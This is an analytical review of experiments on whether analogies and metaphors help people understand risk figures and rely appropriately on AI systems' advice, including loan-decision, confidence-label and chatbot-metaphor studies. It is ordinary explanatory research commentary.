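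The right answer is the risk of stroke for people who don't take the drug. Among a thousand people, halving a risk of 20% prevents 100 strokes, while halving a risk of 0.2% prevents one. Another question, about a toothpaste, relied on the same principle.

Two easier questions were about screening tests for breast and prostate cancer. To answer them, participants had to realise that a positive result can be a false alarm, and that they should therefore ask how many people who test positive have cancer.

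Before each pair of questions, everyone read a short, plain-language introduction to the principle. The control group read nothing else, while four other groups each also read a different analogy. One analogy for the drug questions was that, to know how useful aspirin is against heart attacks, it helps to know the baseline risk of a heart attack. One for the screening questions was that not every car alarm means somebody is trying to steal the car.

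Garcia-Retamero and Galesic report the gains from whichever analogy worked best in each group of participants. On the difficult questions, the best analogy raised the share of highly numerate people who got at least one answer right by 32 percentage points in the United States and 21 in Germany. It raised the share by 20 points among less numerate Germans, but did not help less numerate Americans. On the easy questions, the less numerate gained 29 points in the United States and 14 in Germany, and the highly numerate gained nothing. The researchers had predicted roughly this pattern, because they thought an analogy wouldn't help people who already understood the problem or who understood too little of it to tell which part the analogy explained.

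However, picking the best of four analogies after seeing the results overstates how well analogies work. With about fifty people in each group, the best of four useless analogies would beat the control group by about seven percentage points on average, just by chance. The significance tests appear to have the same problem, since they cover only about 350 of the 1,016 participants. A simple average over all four analogies is fairer. The table shows the percentage of participants who answered at least one of the two questions correctly.

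| Questions and participants | No analogy | Average of four analogies | Best analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, US, less numerate | 51 | 45 | 49 |
| Difficult, US, more numerate | 58 | 68 | 90 |
| Difficult, Germany, less numerate | 24 | 38 | 44 |
| Difficult, Germany, more numerate | 45 | 58 | 66 |
| Easy, US, less numerate | 52 | 70 | 81 |
| Easy, US, more numerate | 84 | 73 | 82 |
| Easy, Germany, less numerate | 59 | 60 | 72 |
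| Easy, Germany, more numerate | 86 | 73 | 84 |

On average, the analogies still helped three of the four groups with the difficult questions, by 10 to 14 points. On the easy questions, they helped only the less numerate Americans. More numerate people in both countries did worse on the easy questions with an analogy than without one, by more than ten points, and this difference is probably not due to chance. It seems an analogy can confuse people who would have understood the plain explanation.

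About half of the participants answered the same questions again three weeks later, without any introduction. By then even the best analogies had no significant effect on the difficult questions, though they still had a significant effect on the easy ones.

These results apply better to some explanations of AI than to others. People who read about the car alarm could apply a relation they knew, between an alarm and a theft, to a test and a disease. An analogy for a system's stated accuracy only has to convey the size of a percentage. The experiments on prenatal risks, radon and balls in a jar are more like the second case, and their results are more mixed.

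### Familiarity and numeracy

To find out why some analogies worked better than others, Garcia-Retamero and Galesic asked other participants to rate them. Analogies worked better when the relation in the source was similar to the relation in the target, and worse when the objects were similar, which fits Gentner's emphasis on relations. Familiar sources also worked better, but this effect was borderline when participants answered immediately (p = .05) and was gone three weeks later (p = .82). Surprisingly, sources that were easy to picture worked worse. These results are suggestive at best, because the analysis estimated the effects of five factors from only sixteen data points (eight analogies in two countries).

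People also differ in what they find familiar. In the United States, the best analogy for the difficult questions compared the drug to eating broccoli to prevent cancer. With it, 90% of the more numerate Americans got at least one answer right, but only 54% of the more numerate Germans did. In Germany, the best analogy was the flu vaccine. IMI PROTECT's *An example of risk ladder*, from a European project on the safety of medicines, warns that smokers and non-smokers may interpret a comparison with cigarettes differently. Using one source of analogies for all users of an AI system will probably suit some of them badly.

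The jar analogy did not help people tell risks apart, and He and colleagues mention as a possible reason that its source is unfamiliar, since people seldom draw balls from jars. This seems only partly right, because anyone can imagine a jar of balls. The analogy also just restates the original risk, and one ball in 900 is no easier to grasp than a 1 in 900 chance of falling ill. A source needs to be something whose frequency or danger people already have a feel for.

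The role of numeracy is less clear, because different experiments found benefits for different people. Analogies may help with problems of medium difficulty, as the medical questions suggest, and which problems are medium would depend on the person's skill. On this account, the smoking comparison helped less numerate people because the ladder had already made the task fairly easy, while analogies didn't help them in the prenatal scenario because the task was too hard. But nobody measured difficulty on a common scale across these experiments, so any task on which an analogy failed can be called too easy or too hard after the fact.

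Many people easily understand a stated accuracy of 75% and would gain little from an analogy, but others struggle with such numbers. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, cites a US national survey in which 30% of people could not convert 20 in 100 to a percentage, and a quarter could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1000 was the largest risk. If an analogy for accuracy helps anyone, it should help people like these, which is why He and colleagues measured numeracy in their loan experiments.

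### Judgements and decisions

In all the experiments above, people remembered, estimated, rated or interpreted a number, but none of them had to act on it. Even the participants who read about Gritagrel chose what information they would want about the drug, but did not decide whether to take it.

Two studies that Garcia-Retamero and Galesic review come closer to real decisions. Edwards and colleagues (2006) explained the risks and benefits of ways of managing diabetes to patients and carers in Britain by comparing them to the chance of a road accident or of winning a lottery. The comparisons did not reliably change how uncertain people felt about which treatment was best, or how satisfied they were with the information. Garcia-Retamero and Galesic suggest that these participants did not need the help, since 68% had some higher education and many already knew a lot about diabetes. That is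 plausible, but Edwards and colleagues did not measure how well participants understood the risks, so people may equally have understood the numbers better and still been torn between the treatments.

Krieger and colleagues (2011) explained to older, low-income women in rural areas how clinical trials assign patients to treatments at random, using comparisons such as the chance that a baby will be a girl or a boy. The explanations improved the women's understanding of chance and randomisation and made them more willing to join a trial. Willingness is an intention rather than a decision, however, and metaphors can persuade people as well as inform them. The increase also doesn't show whether a trial was a good choice for the women who became willing to join.

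## Explaining an AI system's accuracy with an analogy

In the loan experiments of He and colleagues, people learned that an AI system was 75% accurate, some of them with the help of an analogy, and then had to decide whether to keep their own answer or switch to the system's. The results are easier to interpret if we know how people respond to an accuracy figure on its own, and how they would respond if they made the best use of it.

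### How people respond to stated accuracy

Much of the evidence comes from *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019). In the first experiment, 1,994 people made predictions about forty real speed dates. For each date, they read about one dater and what that person thought of the other, predicted whether that person would want a second date, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. The researchers gave some participants no information about the model's accuracy and told others that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. Each figure was true of one of four models the researchers had trained. But the four models made identical predictions for these forty dates and were right about 80% of them, so any difference between the groups came from the stated figure.

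Stating the model's accuracy had a significant but small effect. According to He and colleagues' summary, people who saw no accuracy figure agreed with the model in about 75% of their final answers and switched to its answer in about 30% of initial disagreements. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% changed neither number. At 90% and 95%, agreement rose to about 80%. For people who can't tell right advice from wrong, agreeing five percentage points more often with a model that is right 80% of the time raises accuracy by only three points.

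The model's observed performance mattered more. Halfway through, participants saw their own score and the model's score on the first twenty dates, and after that the stated accuracy had a smaller effect. In a second experiment, the model got only 55% right in the first half, and the stated accuracy had almost no effect on what people did afterwards. An exploratory analysis suggests that people compared the model's score with their own and relied on the model more if it had outscored them, unless its score was far below its stated accuracy.

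These results gave little reason to expect that stating an accuracy of 75% would have much effect on its own. He and colleagues suspected that people didn't fully understand such figures. People may also have understood them well enough but lacked something else they needed to use them.

### What a user can learn from an overall figure

Suppose the AI system is right with probability *p* and the person with probability *q*, in a task with two possible answers. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the AI is right and the person wrong with probability *p*(1 − *q*), and the person is right and the AI wrong with probability *q*(1 − *p*). The chance that the AI is right, given that they disagree, is therefore

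*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)].

Before the loan experiments, He and colleagues ran a pilot in which twenty people decided ten loan applications without advice. They were right 43% of the time. With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.43, the formula gives 0.4275 / 0.535, or about 0.80, so a typical participant who disagreed with the system should have expected it to be right about four times out of five, and should always have switched. The table shows how this probability changes with the person's own accuracy.

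| Person's own accuracy | Chance that a 75% accurate AI is right in a disagreement | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 0.80 | Always switch |
| 60% | 0.67 | Always switch |
| 75% | 0.50 | Makes no difference |
| 85% | 0.35 | Never switch |

The rule is to switch to the AI's answer if the AI is more accurate than you are. It holds even if the errors are not independent. Let *r* be the share of cases that both get right. The AI alone is right in *p* − *r* of all cases and the person alone in *q* − *r*, so the AI is right in more of the disagreements whenever *p* is greater than *q*. How many more depends on how far their mistakes overlap. For the loan task, the chance that the AI is right when the two disagree could be anywhere between about 0.70 and 1.

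Applying this rule requires knowing both *p* and *q*, and the system's stated accuracy gives only *p*. A person who understands what 75% means, but believes they are right 85% of the time, will sensibly ignore the system. An analogy for the system's accuracy can't correct that belief. The feedback screen in the speed-dating experiment gave people both numbers, which may be why it had so much influence.

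An overall accuracy figure is also the same for every case, so the rule gives the same answer in every disagreement. At best, the figure can persuade someone to switch to the system's answer every time, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* counts as compliance rather than appropriate reliance.

Knowing a system's accuracy can still make people more selective about when to rely on it, if their confidence is a good guide to when they are right. Someone who knows that a system is 75% accurate could keep their own answer only when they are more than 75% sure of it. This would have helped little in the loan task. Participants in the pilot were right 68% of the time on the easier cases and 20% of the time on the harder ones, so the average participant should have deferred to a 75% accurate system on both.

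### Figures that vary from case to case

A system could instead give users information about each recommendation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* argues that appropriate reliance requires cues of this kind, but its experiment shows how they can fail. In it, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with the help of a system that combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on the car's specifications. Some participants could see whether the two assessments agreed. When the assessments agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, although the researchers had arranged for the system to be right 75% of the time either way. Seeing that the assessments conflicted did not change people's decisions. A cue is useful only if it is related to whether the advice is right, and participants couldn't tell that this one was unrelated.

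The most common cue is a confidence score, the system's own estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right. A system is well calibrated if its confident answers are usually right and its unconfident ones are wrong more often. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of poor calibration. In the study, 184 people solved twenty logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, before and after seeing advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. Each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The label fitted the advice on eight puzzles, where the advice was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and was reversed on seven.

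The labels were almost worthless on those fifteen puzzles, but people followed them anyway. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between first and final answers when the label matched whether the advice was correct, and by 2 points when it did not. More often than not, people whose first answer was wrong accepted correct advice labelled high confidence and rejected correct advice labelled low confidence. People whose first answer was right were more likely to abandon it when the wrong advice was labelled high confidence. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a confidence label can therefore lead people to accept some advice and reject other advice, but whether they choose well depends on the system's calibration.

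Fregosi and colleagues used words for the labels partly because percentages are ambiguous. They note that earlier researchers treated 75% confidence as high in one study and as medium in another. Participants may also disagree about whether 75% is high, and an analogy could give them a common reference point.

### The first loan experiment

He and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and analysed the answers of 281 of them. Each person worked through two example applications and then ten real ones, answering before and after seeing the system's recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also saw that the system was 75% accurate. The third saw the recommendation, the accuracy and an analogy, which varied between participants but stayed the same for all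 ten cases. The analogy was that the system was about as reliable as the AstraZeneca vaccine is at protecting against covid, as the five-day weather forecast, or as French trains are at running on time.

The researchers registered four predictions before they collected data, and the results supported none of them. They predicted that stated accuracy would change reliance, that an analogy would change it more, and that the analogy's effect would depend on both a person's numeracy and their familiarity with the analogy's source.

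| What the group saw | Participants | Average final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 87 | 54% |
| Advice and stated accuracy | 92 | 55% |
| Advice, stated accuracy and an analogy | 102 | 48% |

The groups differed significantly only in final accuracy (p = .003), which was lowest in the group with analogies. They did not differ significantly in agreement fraction, switch fraction, accuracy under initial disagreement, RAIR or RSR, or on any of the four scales of subjective trust. One of these scales measured how well people felt they could understand and predict the system, so the analogies did not, on average, make people feel they understood it better.

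All three groups relied on the system too little. The system was right in seven of the ten cases, so always following it would have scored 70%, but participants averaged 52%. Most of them (83.6%) changed their answer at least once, but they kept their first answer in 77.6% of all decisions, often because the system gave the same answer.

He and colleagues point out that the mistakes were evenly split, with 49.3% coming from following wrong advice and 50.7% from rejecting right advice. Participants made mistakes in 48% of all decisions, so following wrong advice accounted for about 24% of all decisions. The advice was wrong in only 30% of cases, which means participants followed about 79% of the wrong advice. By the same calculation, they followed only about 65% of the right advice. If they had followed the same amount of advice at random, about 58% of their decisions would have been correct,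 rather than 52%.

The choice of cases probably explains this. The researchers deliberately included applications whose outcomes were hard to predict, and people in the pilot got only one in five of the harder ones right, far worse than guessing. The facts in such cases suggest the wrong answer, so most people misjudge whether the advice is right.

Numeracy made no significant difference. Participants rated their own ease with numbers, and those in the lowest quarter were right in 55% of cases, compared with 50% for the highest quarter (p = .25). Within the group that saw analogies, numeracy did not correlate with any measure of reliance. However, the average rating was 4.48 out of 6, so the study may have included few people who find a figure like 75% difficult, and analogies should help those people most.

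A general willingness to trust automated systems did predict behaviour. People with more of it switched more often (r = .27). Their RAIR was higher (r = .27) but their RSR was lower (r = −.18), so they were more ready to follow both right and wrong advice. They were still more accurate overall (r = .20) because the system was more accurate than they were.

### What participants thought of the analogies

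Participants rated the usefulness of each analogy on a five-point scale, giving the weather forecast an average of 3.74, the vaccine 3.34 and French trains 2.42. Those most familiar with an analogy's source rated the analogy 4.00 on average, while those least familiar rated it 2.06. Participants also felt they understood the system better when the source was familiar (3.39 against 2.88). Yet familiarity had no significant effect on accuracy or on any measure of reliance.

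He and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings, and classified 57 of the comments as negative, 32 as positive and 4 as neutral. Of the people who made negative comments, 14 thought the percentage was clear enough without an analogy and 14 didn't know the source. Nine found the explanation too unspecific to help with their decisions, a criticism that also applies to any overall figure given without an analogy. Eight did not trust the source.

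Some comments show the kinds of inferences that structure-mapping theory predicts. One participant, who distrusted long-range forecasts, wrote "so I thought the same of the system", relying on their own experience of the weather even though they had read that the system was 75% accurate. Another compared the system to a vaccine that fails in some people because human biology varies, and concluded that a credit system must sometimes fail because it can't take every aspect of human behaviour into account. This inference reasonably carries a causal explanation from source to target, but it doesn't identify the applicants for whom the system fails. A third participant thought French trains were very punctual, so they did not believe the comparison.

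The sources also differ in how well they fit. A forecast is either right or wrong, much like a loan recommendation. A late train still reaches its destination, so a reader could conclude that the system's failures are mild. The vaccine fits worst. An efficacy of 75% means that vaccinated people catch the disease 75% less often than unvaccinated people, not that the vaccine prevents the disease in three out of four people, since many of them would not have caught it anyway. Garcia-Retamero and Galesic used analogies to clear up this same confusion about baseline risk. The poor fit does not seem to have bothered participants, one of whom said they would get a vaccine with 75% efficacy.

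### The second loan experiment

Each participant in the first experiment saw only one source, and their feelings about it might have obscured the effect of analogies in general. He and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which each of 248 new participants saw all three sources. Participants decided twelve loan applications in three sets of four, with a different analogy for each set. The system was wrong about one application in each set, so its accuracy stayed at 75%.

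Before each group of cases, participants rated on a six-point scale how familiar they were with the source, how much they trusted it, and how confident they were that they could estimate its reliability as a number.

| Source | Familiarity | Trust | Confidence in estimating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| French trains | 1.70 | 3.57 | 2.77 |
| Five-day weather forecast | 5.08 | 3.85 | 3.79 |
| AstraZeneca vaccine | 4.65 | 4.36 | 4.00 |

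Participants behaved much the same with all three analogies despite the large differences in familiarity. The p-values for the agreement and switch fractions were .91 and .81, and no other measure came close to a significant difference. He and colleagues conclude that individual feelings about the sources had not distorted the first experiment, and that analogies for stated accuracy are not enough to produce appropriate reliance.

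The second conclusion does not follow from this experiment, because every participant saw an analogy in every case. Without a comparison group, the experiment cannot show whether the analogies all helped equally, all did equal harm or all had no effect.

The experiment can test whether familiar sources work better than unfamiliar ones. If analogies improved reliance by helping people grasp what 75% means, the weather forecast should have improved it more than a train service that most participants knew nothing about. It did not, which is some evidence against the idea, though the test was not very sensitive. The stated accuracy was 75% throughout, so a participant who understood it better after reading about the weather could use that understanding when reading about the trains. The measures were also coarse. Each group of four cases contained one wrong recommendation, so a person's RSR for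 a given source depended on a single decision, which counted only if their first answer to that case had been right.

There was weak evidence that attitudes to the source carry over to the system. Participants who trusted the source more switched slightly more often (r = .077, p = .036), but this correlation missed the researchers' significance threshold of .025 and would explain well under 1% of the variation. Confidence in estimating the source's reliability correlated with RAIR at r = .087, which passed the threshold. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people with more confidence in the AI system rely on it more appropriately. But participants were rating their confidence in estimating things like the punctuality of French trains, not their confidence in the AI.

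### Weighing the authors' explanation

He and colleagues conclude that people understood the stated accuracy well enough, and that under-reliance must have another cause. They think participants probably overestimated their own skill at judging loans. The analogies may then have lowered accuracy by reminding people that the system makes mistakes, so that following it seemed riskier than trusting their own answer.

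He and colleagues did not test the first step of this argument, that analogies improve understanding of the system's accuracy. They acknowledge this, but still write that users who understand accuracy better are no better at calibrating their reliance. Participants who saw analogies did not feel that they understood the system better than the other groups did. People who knew the analogy's source did feel that they understood it better, but they may simply be people who give higher ratings. So the analogies may have improved understanding without changing behaviour, or they may not have improved understanding at all. Asking participants a question such as how many of the next twenty recommendations they expected to be right would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

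Overestimation of one's own skill is a plausible cause of the general under-reliance, since it would lead someone to apply the switching rule and still keep their own answer. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied it directly in another experiment, but in the loan experiments nobody asked participants how well they thought they were doing. Overestimation also doesn't explain why the group with analogies did worse than the others, because people were assigned to groups at random and all three groups should have been equally overconfident on average at the start. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies increased the overconfidence, but have no measurement to support this.

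The tests of reliance also give little support to the idea that analogies made people avoid the system. The paper's discussion refers several times to a decline in reliance among people who saw analogies, and once calls it significant, but none of the tests found one. A decline too small to detect could hardly have caused the loss of accuracy. When a system is right 70% of the time, people who reject more advice regardless of its quality lose 0.4 points of accuracy for every point their agreement with the system falls. The group with analogies scored seven points below the group that saw only the stated accuracy, and to lose that much this way they would have had to reject nearly two more recommendations out of ten. With about a hundred people in each group, the tests would almost certainly have detected a change that large. A seven-point drop in agreement would have been enough if every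 extra recommendation they rejected had been right, but reminding people that the system can be wrong gives them no reason to reject only the correct advice.

The group with analogies may instead have given worse first answers. Participants gave their first answer to each case before they saw any advice on it, so a difference there could be partly luck. He and colleagues compare the groups on final accuracy, but not on how much accuracy rose from first to final answers, which would separate the effect of the advice from the quality of the first answers. A p-value of .003 makes pure chance unlikely, but less so when only one of six measures gave a significant result. The finding that analogies made people less accurate has no good explanation yet, and it would be unwise to rely much on it before someone replicates it.

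This question does not need a new experiment, because He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2025) released their data and code in *User Interaction Dataset for CSCW 2023 paper*. The data include people's decisions before and after the advice.

The data could also clarify what advice participants saw. According to the paper, the researchers trained a regression model on past loans and chose six cases that it predicted correctly and four that it got wrong. If the system had given the model's predictions as advice, it would have been right six times out of ten, not the seven the paper reports. But the paper's breakdown of mistakes shows that in each of the ten cases, some participants wrongly followed the advice and others wrongly rejected it, which is only possible if the system gave different participants different advice on the same case. The reported rates of agreement and error also fit seven correct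 recommendations out of ten. The researchers therefore seem to have used the model to choose the cases, and spread the system's three mistakes over different cases for different participants.

The gap between 75% and 70% hardly matters, since the chance that the system was right in a disagreement is still about 0.76. How the mistakes were distributed matters more. If they were unrelated to the features of an application, they were random, and following every recommendation was close to the best anyone could do. In that case, participants could have gained a great deal by relying on the system more, but had almost no chance of getting better at spotting its errors, whatever explanation they saw.

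### What the experiments did not vary

He and colleagues used a single level of accuracy, 75%. They deliberately avoided 90% and 95% because participants who wanted the bonus would have an obvious reason to follow such a system, and they wanted real uncertainty. But 90% and 95% were the only levels at which stated accuracy had changed behaviour in the speed-dating experiment. If people regard 75% as mediocre, an analogy that makes the figure clearer may only confirm that impression.

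An experiment that tests only one level of accuracy also cannot show whether an analogy makes people more sensitive to accuracy, which was the reason for using the analogy. In the research on medical risk, the jar of balls lowered people's ratings of a small risk and a larger one by about the same amount, and researchers could not have found this by testing only one risk. An equivalent test for AI would give different people systems with accuracies of, say, 60%, 75% and 95%, each with and without an analogy. If analogies improve understanding, reliance should rise more steeply with accuracy among the people who see them. Some of these people would then rely on the 60% system less than they would have without the analogy, which would be a success if they were more than 60% accurate themselves.

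He and colleagues described their work as the first attempt to explain such a measure by analogy, and it may still be the only direct test. They suggest next explaining that a system is less reliable on unusual cases, or explaining its confidence in individual predictions. Either would give people information that differs from one recommendation to the next. A weather forecast is a natural analogy for confidence scores, since many people already treat a 90% chance of rain differently from a 60% chance. But participants in Fregosi and colleagues' logic-puzzle study readily followed confidence labels without any analogy, including reversed ones. Making confidence easier to understand would help users only if the system's confidence were well calibrated. Otherwise, it would lead them to follow more of the system's confident mistakes.

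## Describing an AI system as a familiar kind of agent or tool

Describing an AI system as a trained professional or an inexperienced teenager conveys much more than comparing its accuracy to that of a weather forecast, which is meant to convey a single number. People expect a professional to be polite, know the job and make mistakes only in unusual cases, while they expect a teenager to get simple things wrong. Each metaphor creates several expectations at once, including some that its author may not have intended.

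Psychologists have found that people judge one another mainly on warmth (whether someone seems friendly and sincere) and competence (whether they seem intelligent and skilful). *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) used these two dimensions to choose metaphors for a chatbot. Fifty people rated each candidate metaphor, and the researchers picked four: a trained professional (warm and competent), a shrewd travel executive (competent but cold), a toddler (warm but not competent) and an inexperienced teenager (neither).

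### A chatbot introduced as a toddler or a professional

In the first study, 140 people messaged what they believed was an AI system to plan a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris, choosing flights and a hotel. Before they began, most read that the bot was "modeled after" one of the four characters, while a control group read no metaphor. The bot was actually one of five customer-support workers, who searched a fixed database and gave neutral answers. The workers did not know which metaphor a participant had read, so all the groups dealt with essentially the same system.

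Before using the system, participants rated how usable they expected it to be, for example whether it would be frustrating or meet their requirements. After using it, they rated how usable it had been, whether they wanted to continue using it, and how willing they were to cooperate with and help it. In a separate study, 80 other people read one of the metaphors and, without using the system, rated how likely they were to try one like it. All the scales run from 1 to 5.

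| Measure | What it concerns | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected usability before use | Attitude | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | Attitude | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it | Willingness | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate with it | Willingness | 4.39 | 3.69 |
| Interest in trying it (other participants) | Willingness | 1.50 | 2.95 |

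People who expected less of the system liked it more after using it, but people who only read about a system with a modest metaphor had little interest in trying it. The control group expected about as much (2.99) as people who read that the bot was like a professional or an executive, so the metaphors affected expectations mostly when they were modest and lowered them.

People who read a warm metaphor for the bot were more willing to cooperate with it (4.23 against 3.85). They also wrote more, averaging 101 words instead of 82, and spent about four minutes longer with it. But they did not rate it as significantly warmer after using it, and they were no more likely to want to keep using it.

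The bot looked up flights and hotels. The researchers did not record whether people accepted its good suggestions and rejected its bad ones, so none of these measures captures reliance case by case.

### Surprise and disappointment

Khadpe and colleagues tested two theories about expectations. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so high expectations lead to high ratings. According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by comparing it with what they expected, so high expectations lead to low ratings. The results for competence fit contrast theory. They conclude that people are less forgiving of mistakes by a system they expect to be competent.

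Judging by the ratings, the bot pleasantly surprised people more than it disappointed them. Even people who read about a professional or an executive rated it about half a point higher after use than before. Those who read about a toddler or a teenager raised their ratings by 1.6 points. On average, the bot did better than both groups had expected, which is unsurprising because it was secretly a person. Khadpe and colleagues did not test a poor system, where a flattering metaphor should do the most damage.

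A second study, with about twenty people per metaphor, suggests that much of the effect comes from the toddler metaphor. Intention to keep using the bot averaged 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. The toddler average was significantly higher than each of the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. Few designers would introduce a travel assistant as a toddler, and a more plausible modest metaphor may have a much smaller effect.

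Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, found a different pattern with real language models, which they described by capability instead of by metaphor. Each of the 162 participants first saw a page that named a model and gave it scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of them, the page described a better model than the one they were about to use, and for another third, a worse one. Participants then worked with the actual model to produce an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms.

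Before using the model, people who had read the inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the modest one. After use, the first group lowered their ratings and the second group raised theirs, but the gap did not fully close, even though the first group had worse models overall. Two-thirds of the first group used the weakest model in a family and two-thirds of the second used the strongest, because the strongest model can't be oversold and the weakest can't be undersold.

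In Khadpe and colleagues' study, by contrast, the modest metaphors led to higher ratings after use. One possible reason is that a human travel agent far exceeds what people expect of a toddler, while an older chatbot differs less obviously from a newer one. The tasks may matter too. People can easily tell whether a bot has found them a flight, but the quality of a joke is partly a matter of opinion, which leaves more room for them to see what they expect. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT, when a fluent chatbot was more surprising.

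In Morabito and colleagues' study, changes in people's impressions were associated with whether they said the model had met their expectations, but not with how good their finished work was. The association is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who come to like a model for any reason tend to say it met their expectations.

The descriptions may also have changed behaviour. People who had read the inflated description submitted acronyms about twice as close to the model's own wording as people who had read the modest one. This is a form of reliance, but it can't be classed as over-reliance because an acronym isn't right or wrong. The two groups also mostly used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

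### The metaphors people already hold

People usually have a metaphor for AI before a designer offers one. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They collected almost 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into twenty groups. The largest were a tool and a brain (10% each), a search engine (9%) and an assistant (8%). Only 0.5% described AI as a thief. The share of answers that treated AI as human-like rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons with a teacher or a friend became more common, while those with a computer or a search engine became rarer.

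The researchers also used a language model to score each metaphor for warmth and competence, and asked people how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to adopt it. People whose metaphors scored higher on warmth and competence reported more trust and more willingness to adopt AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, date and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised these figures to 21% and 18%. The scores are rough, since the model scored both "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm.

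These results are correlations, and they concern people's attitudes toward AI and their willingness to use it. A person may trust AI because they think of it as a wise friend, or may call it a wise friend because it has worked well for them. The second possibility would explain why metaphors that suggest competence were associated with more willingness to use AI in this survey but less in Khadpe and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers chose the metaphor.

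Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, come closer to measuring behaviour. They studied how often people ask a language model to make a personal judgement for them, such as whether to quit a job, instead of asking for help thinking it through. In an experiment with 520 people, those with warmer and more positive perceptions of AI asked for such judgements more often. The result is again an association, and because such questions have no agreed answer, it doesn't show whether these people relied on the model too much.

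### Do people follow right and wrong advice differently?

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned people to watch either no video or one of three they had made about language models, each under five minutes long. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions.

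In the first study, with 470 people, the companion video led viewers to attribute more thoughts and feelings to language models than the other participants did. But they trusted the models' answers less than people who watched the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7).

In the second study, 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions, such as how long food takes to reach the stomach. Each question had two possible answers and appeared with a response from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong and, independently of this, half contradicted themselves. For example, one said that people can dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there.

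The videos made no significant difference to overall reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76% of the time without a video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video. They were poor at telling right advice from wrong. They agreed with Theta about 71% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The questions were hard enough that people often seem to have made the same mistakes as Theta.

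Overall, people agreed less with responses that contradicted themselves than with consistent ones (62% against 85%), and the one effect of the machine video was to widen this gap (57% against 87%). Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a language model as a machine helps people stay vigilant. In this experiment, though, extra vigilance was unlikely to improve accuracy, because self-contradictory responses were right as often as consistent ones. It would help with a real system that contradicted itself more often when it was wrong. The video also explained how language models work, and that explanation may have had more effect than the word "machine".

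People answered each question only once, after seeing Theta's response. It is therefore impossible to calculate RAIR or RSR, or to know how often the advice changed someone's mind.

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people check an AI system's work less carefully when they think of it as a colleague. They gave 813 managers in finance and human resources twenty minutes to review up to five documents with deliberate errors. The managers read that the documents came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. Missing an error resembles over-reliance, because the manager accepts work that is wrong.

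On average, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome. But the researchers found effects among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, about 23% of those in the initial survey. In this group, managers who read about an AI tool averaged 44 on a 100-point measure of review accuracy, and those who read about an AI employee scored about 7 points lower. They also took less personal responsibility for the documents and were 22 percentage points more likely to ask for further review, which might catch some of the errors they missed.

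Fortune (2026) reported that calling AI an employee makes human workers worse at their jobs, a much broader claim than the result in the draft. If the share of such managers was the same among those who finished the experiment, only about sixty of them saw each version of the label. Besides the label, the descriptions differed in length of service. Managers had only recently started using the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, which may have made its work seem safer. But the human Alex had been there just as long, and managers did not review Alex's work less accurately, so length of service probably isn't the whole explanation.

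### The case for and against a modest metaphor

The argument for describing an AI system modestly is that people who expect less are easier to please. A company that introduces its chatbot as a trainee is less likely to disappoint users when the chatbot fails, and users who stay after a first mistake have time to learn what it does well. Khadpe and colleagues' results support the claim that people with lower expectations are easier to please, but only for a system that performs well. Whether a modest description also protects a weak system is unknown.

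A modest description may discourage people from trying a good system, so they never find out that it is good. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people try a system described as a professional and half of them keep using it, which leaves 30 users. If only 25 try the same system when it is described as a beginner, it ends up with fewer users even if they all stay. Khadpe and colleagues' ratings don't show which effect is larger, because no participant chose whether to try the bot and then whether to keep using it. People who had only read about the modest metaphors also expected to be less cooperative and less tolerant of errors.

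Khadpe and colleagues suggest a compromise that they did not test. A chatbot could attract users with a metaphor that implies competence, then lower their expectations as soon as they begin, for instance by introducing itself as a professional in training. Morabito and colleagues' results also raise doubts about how much a modest description helps, since people who read one still thought less of the model after using it.

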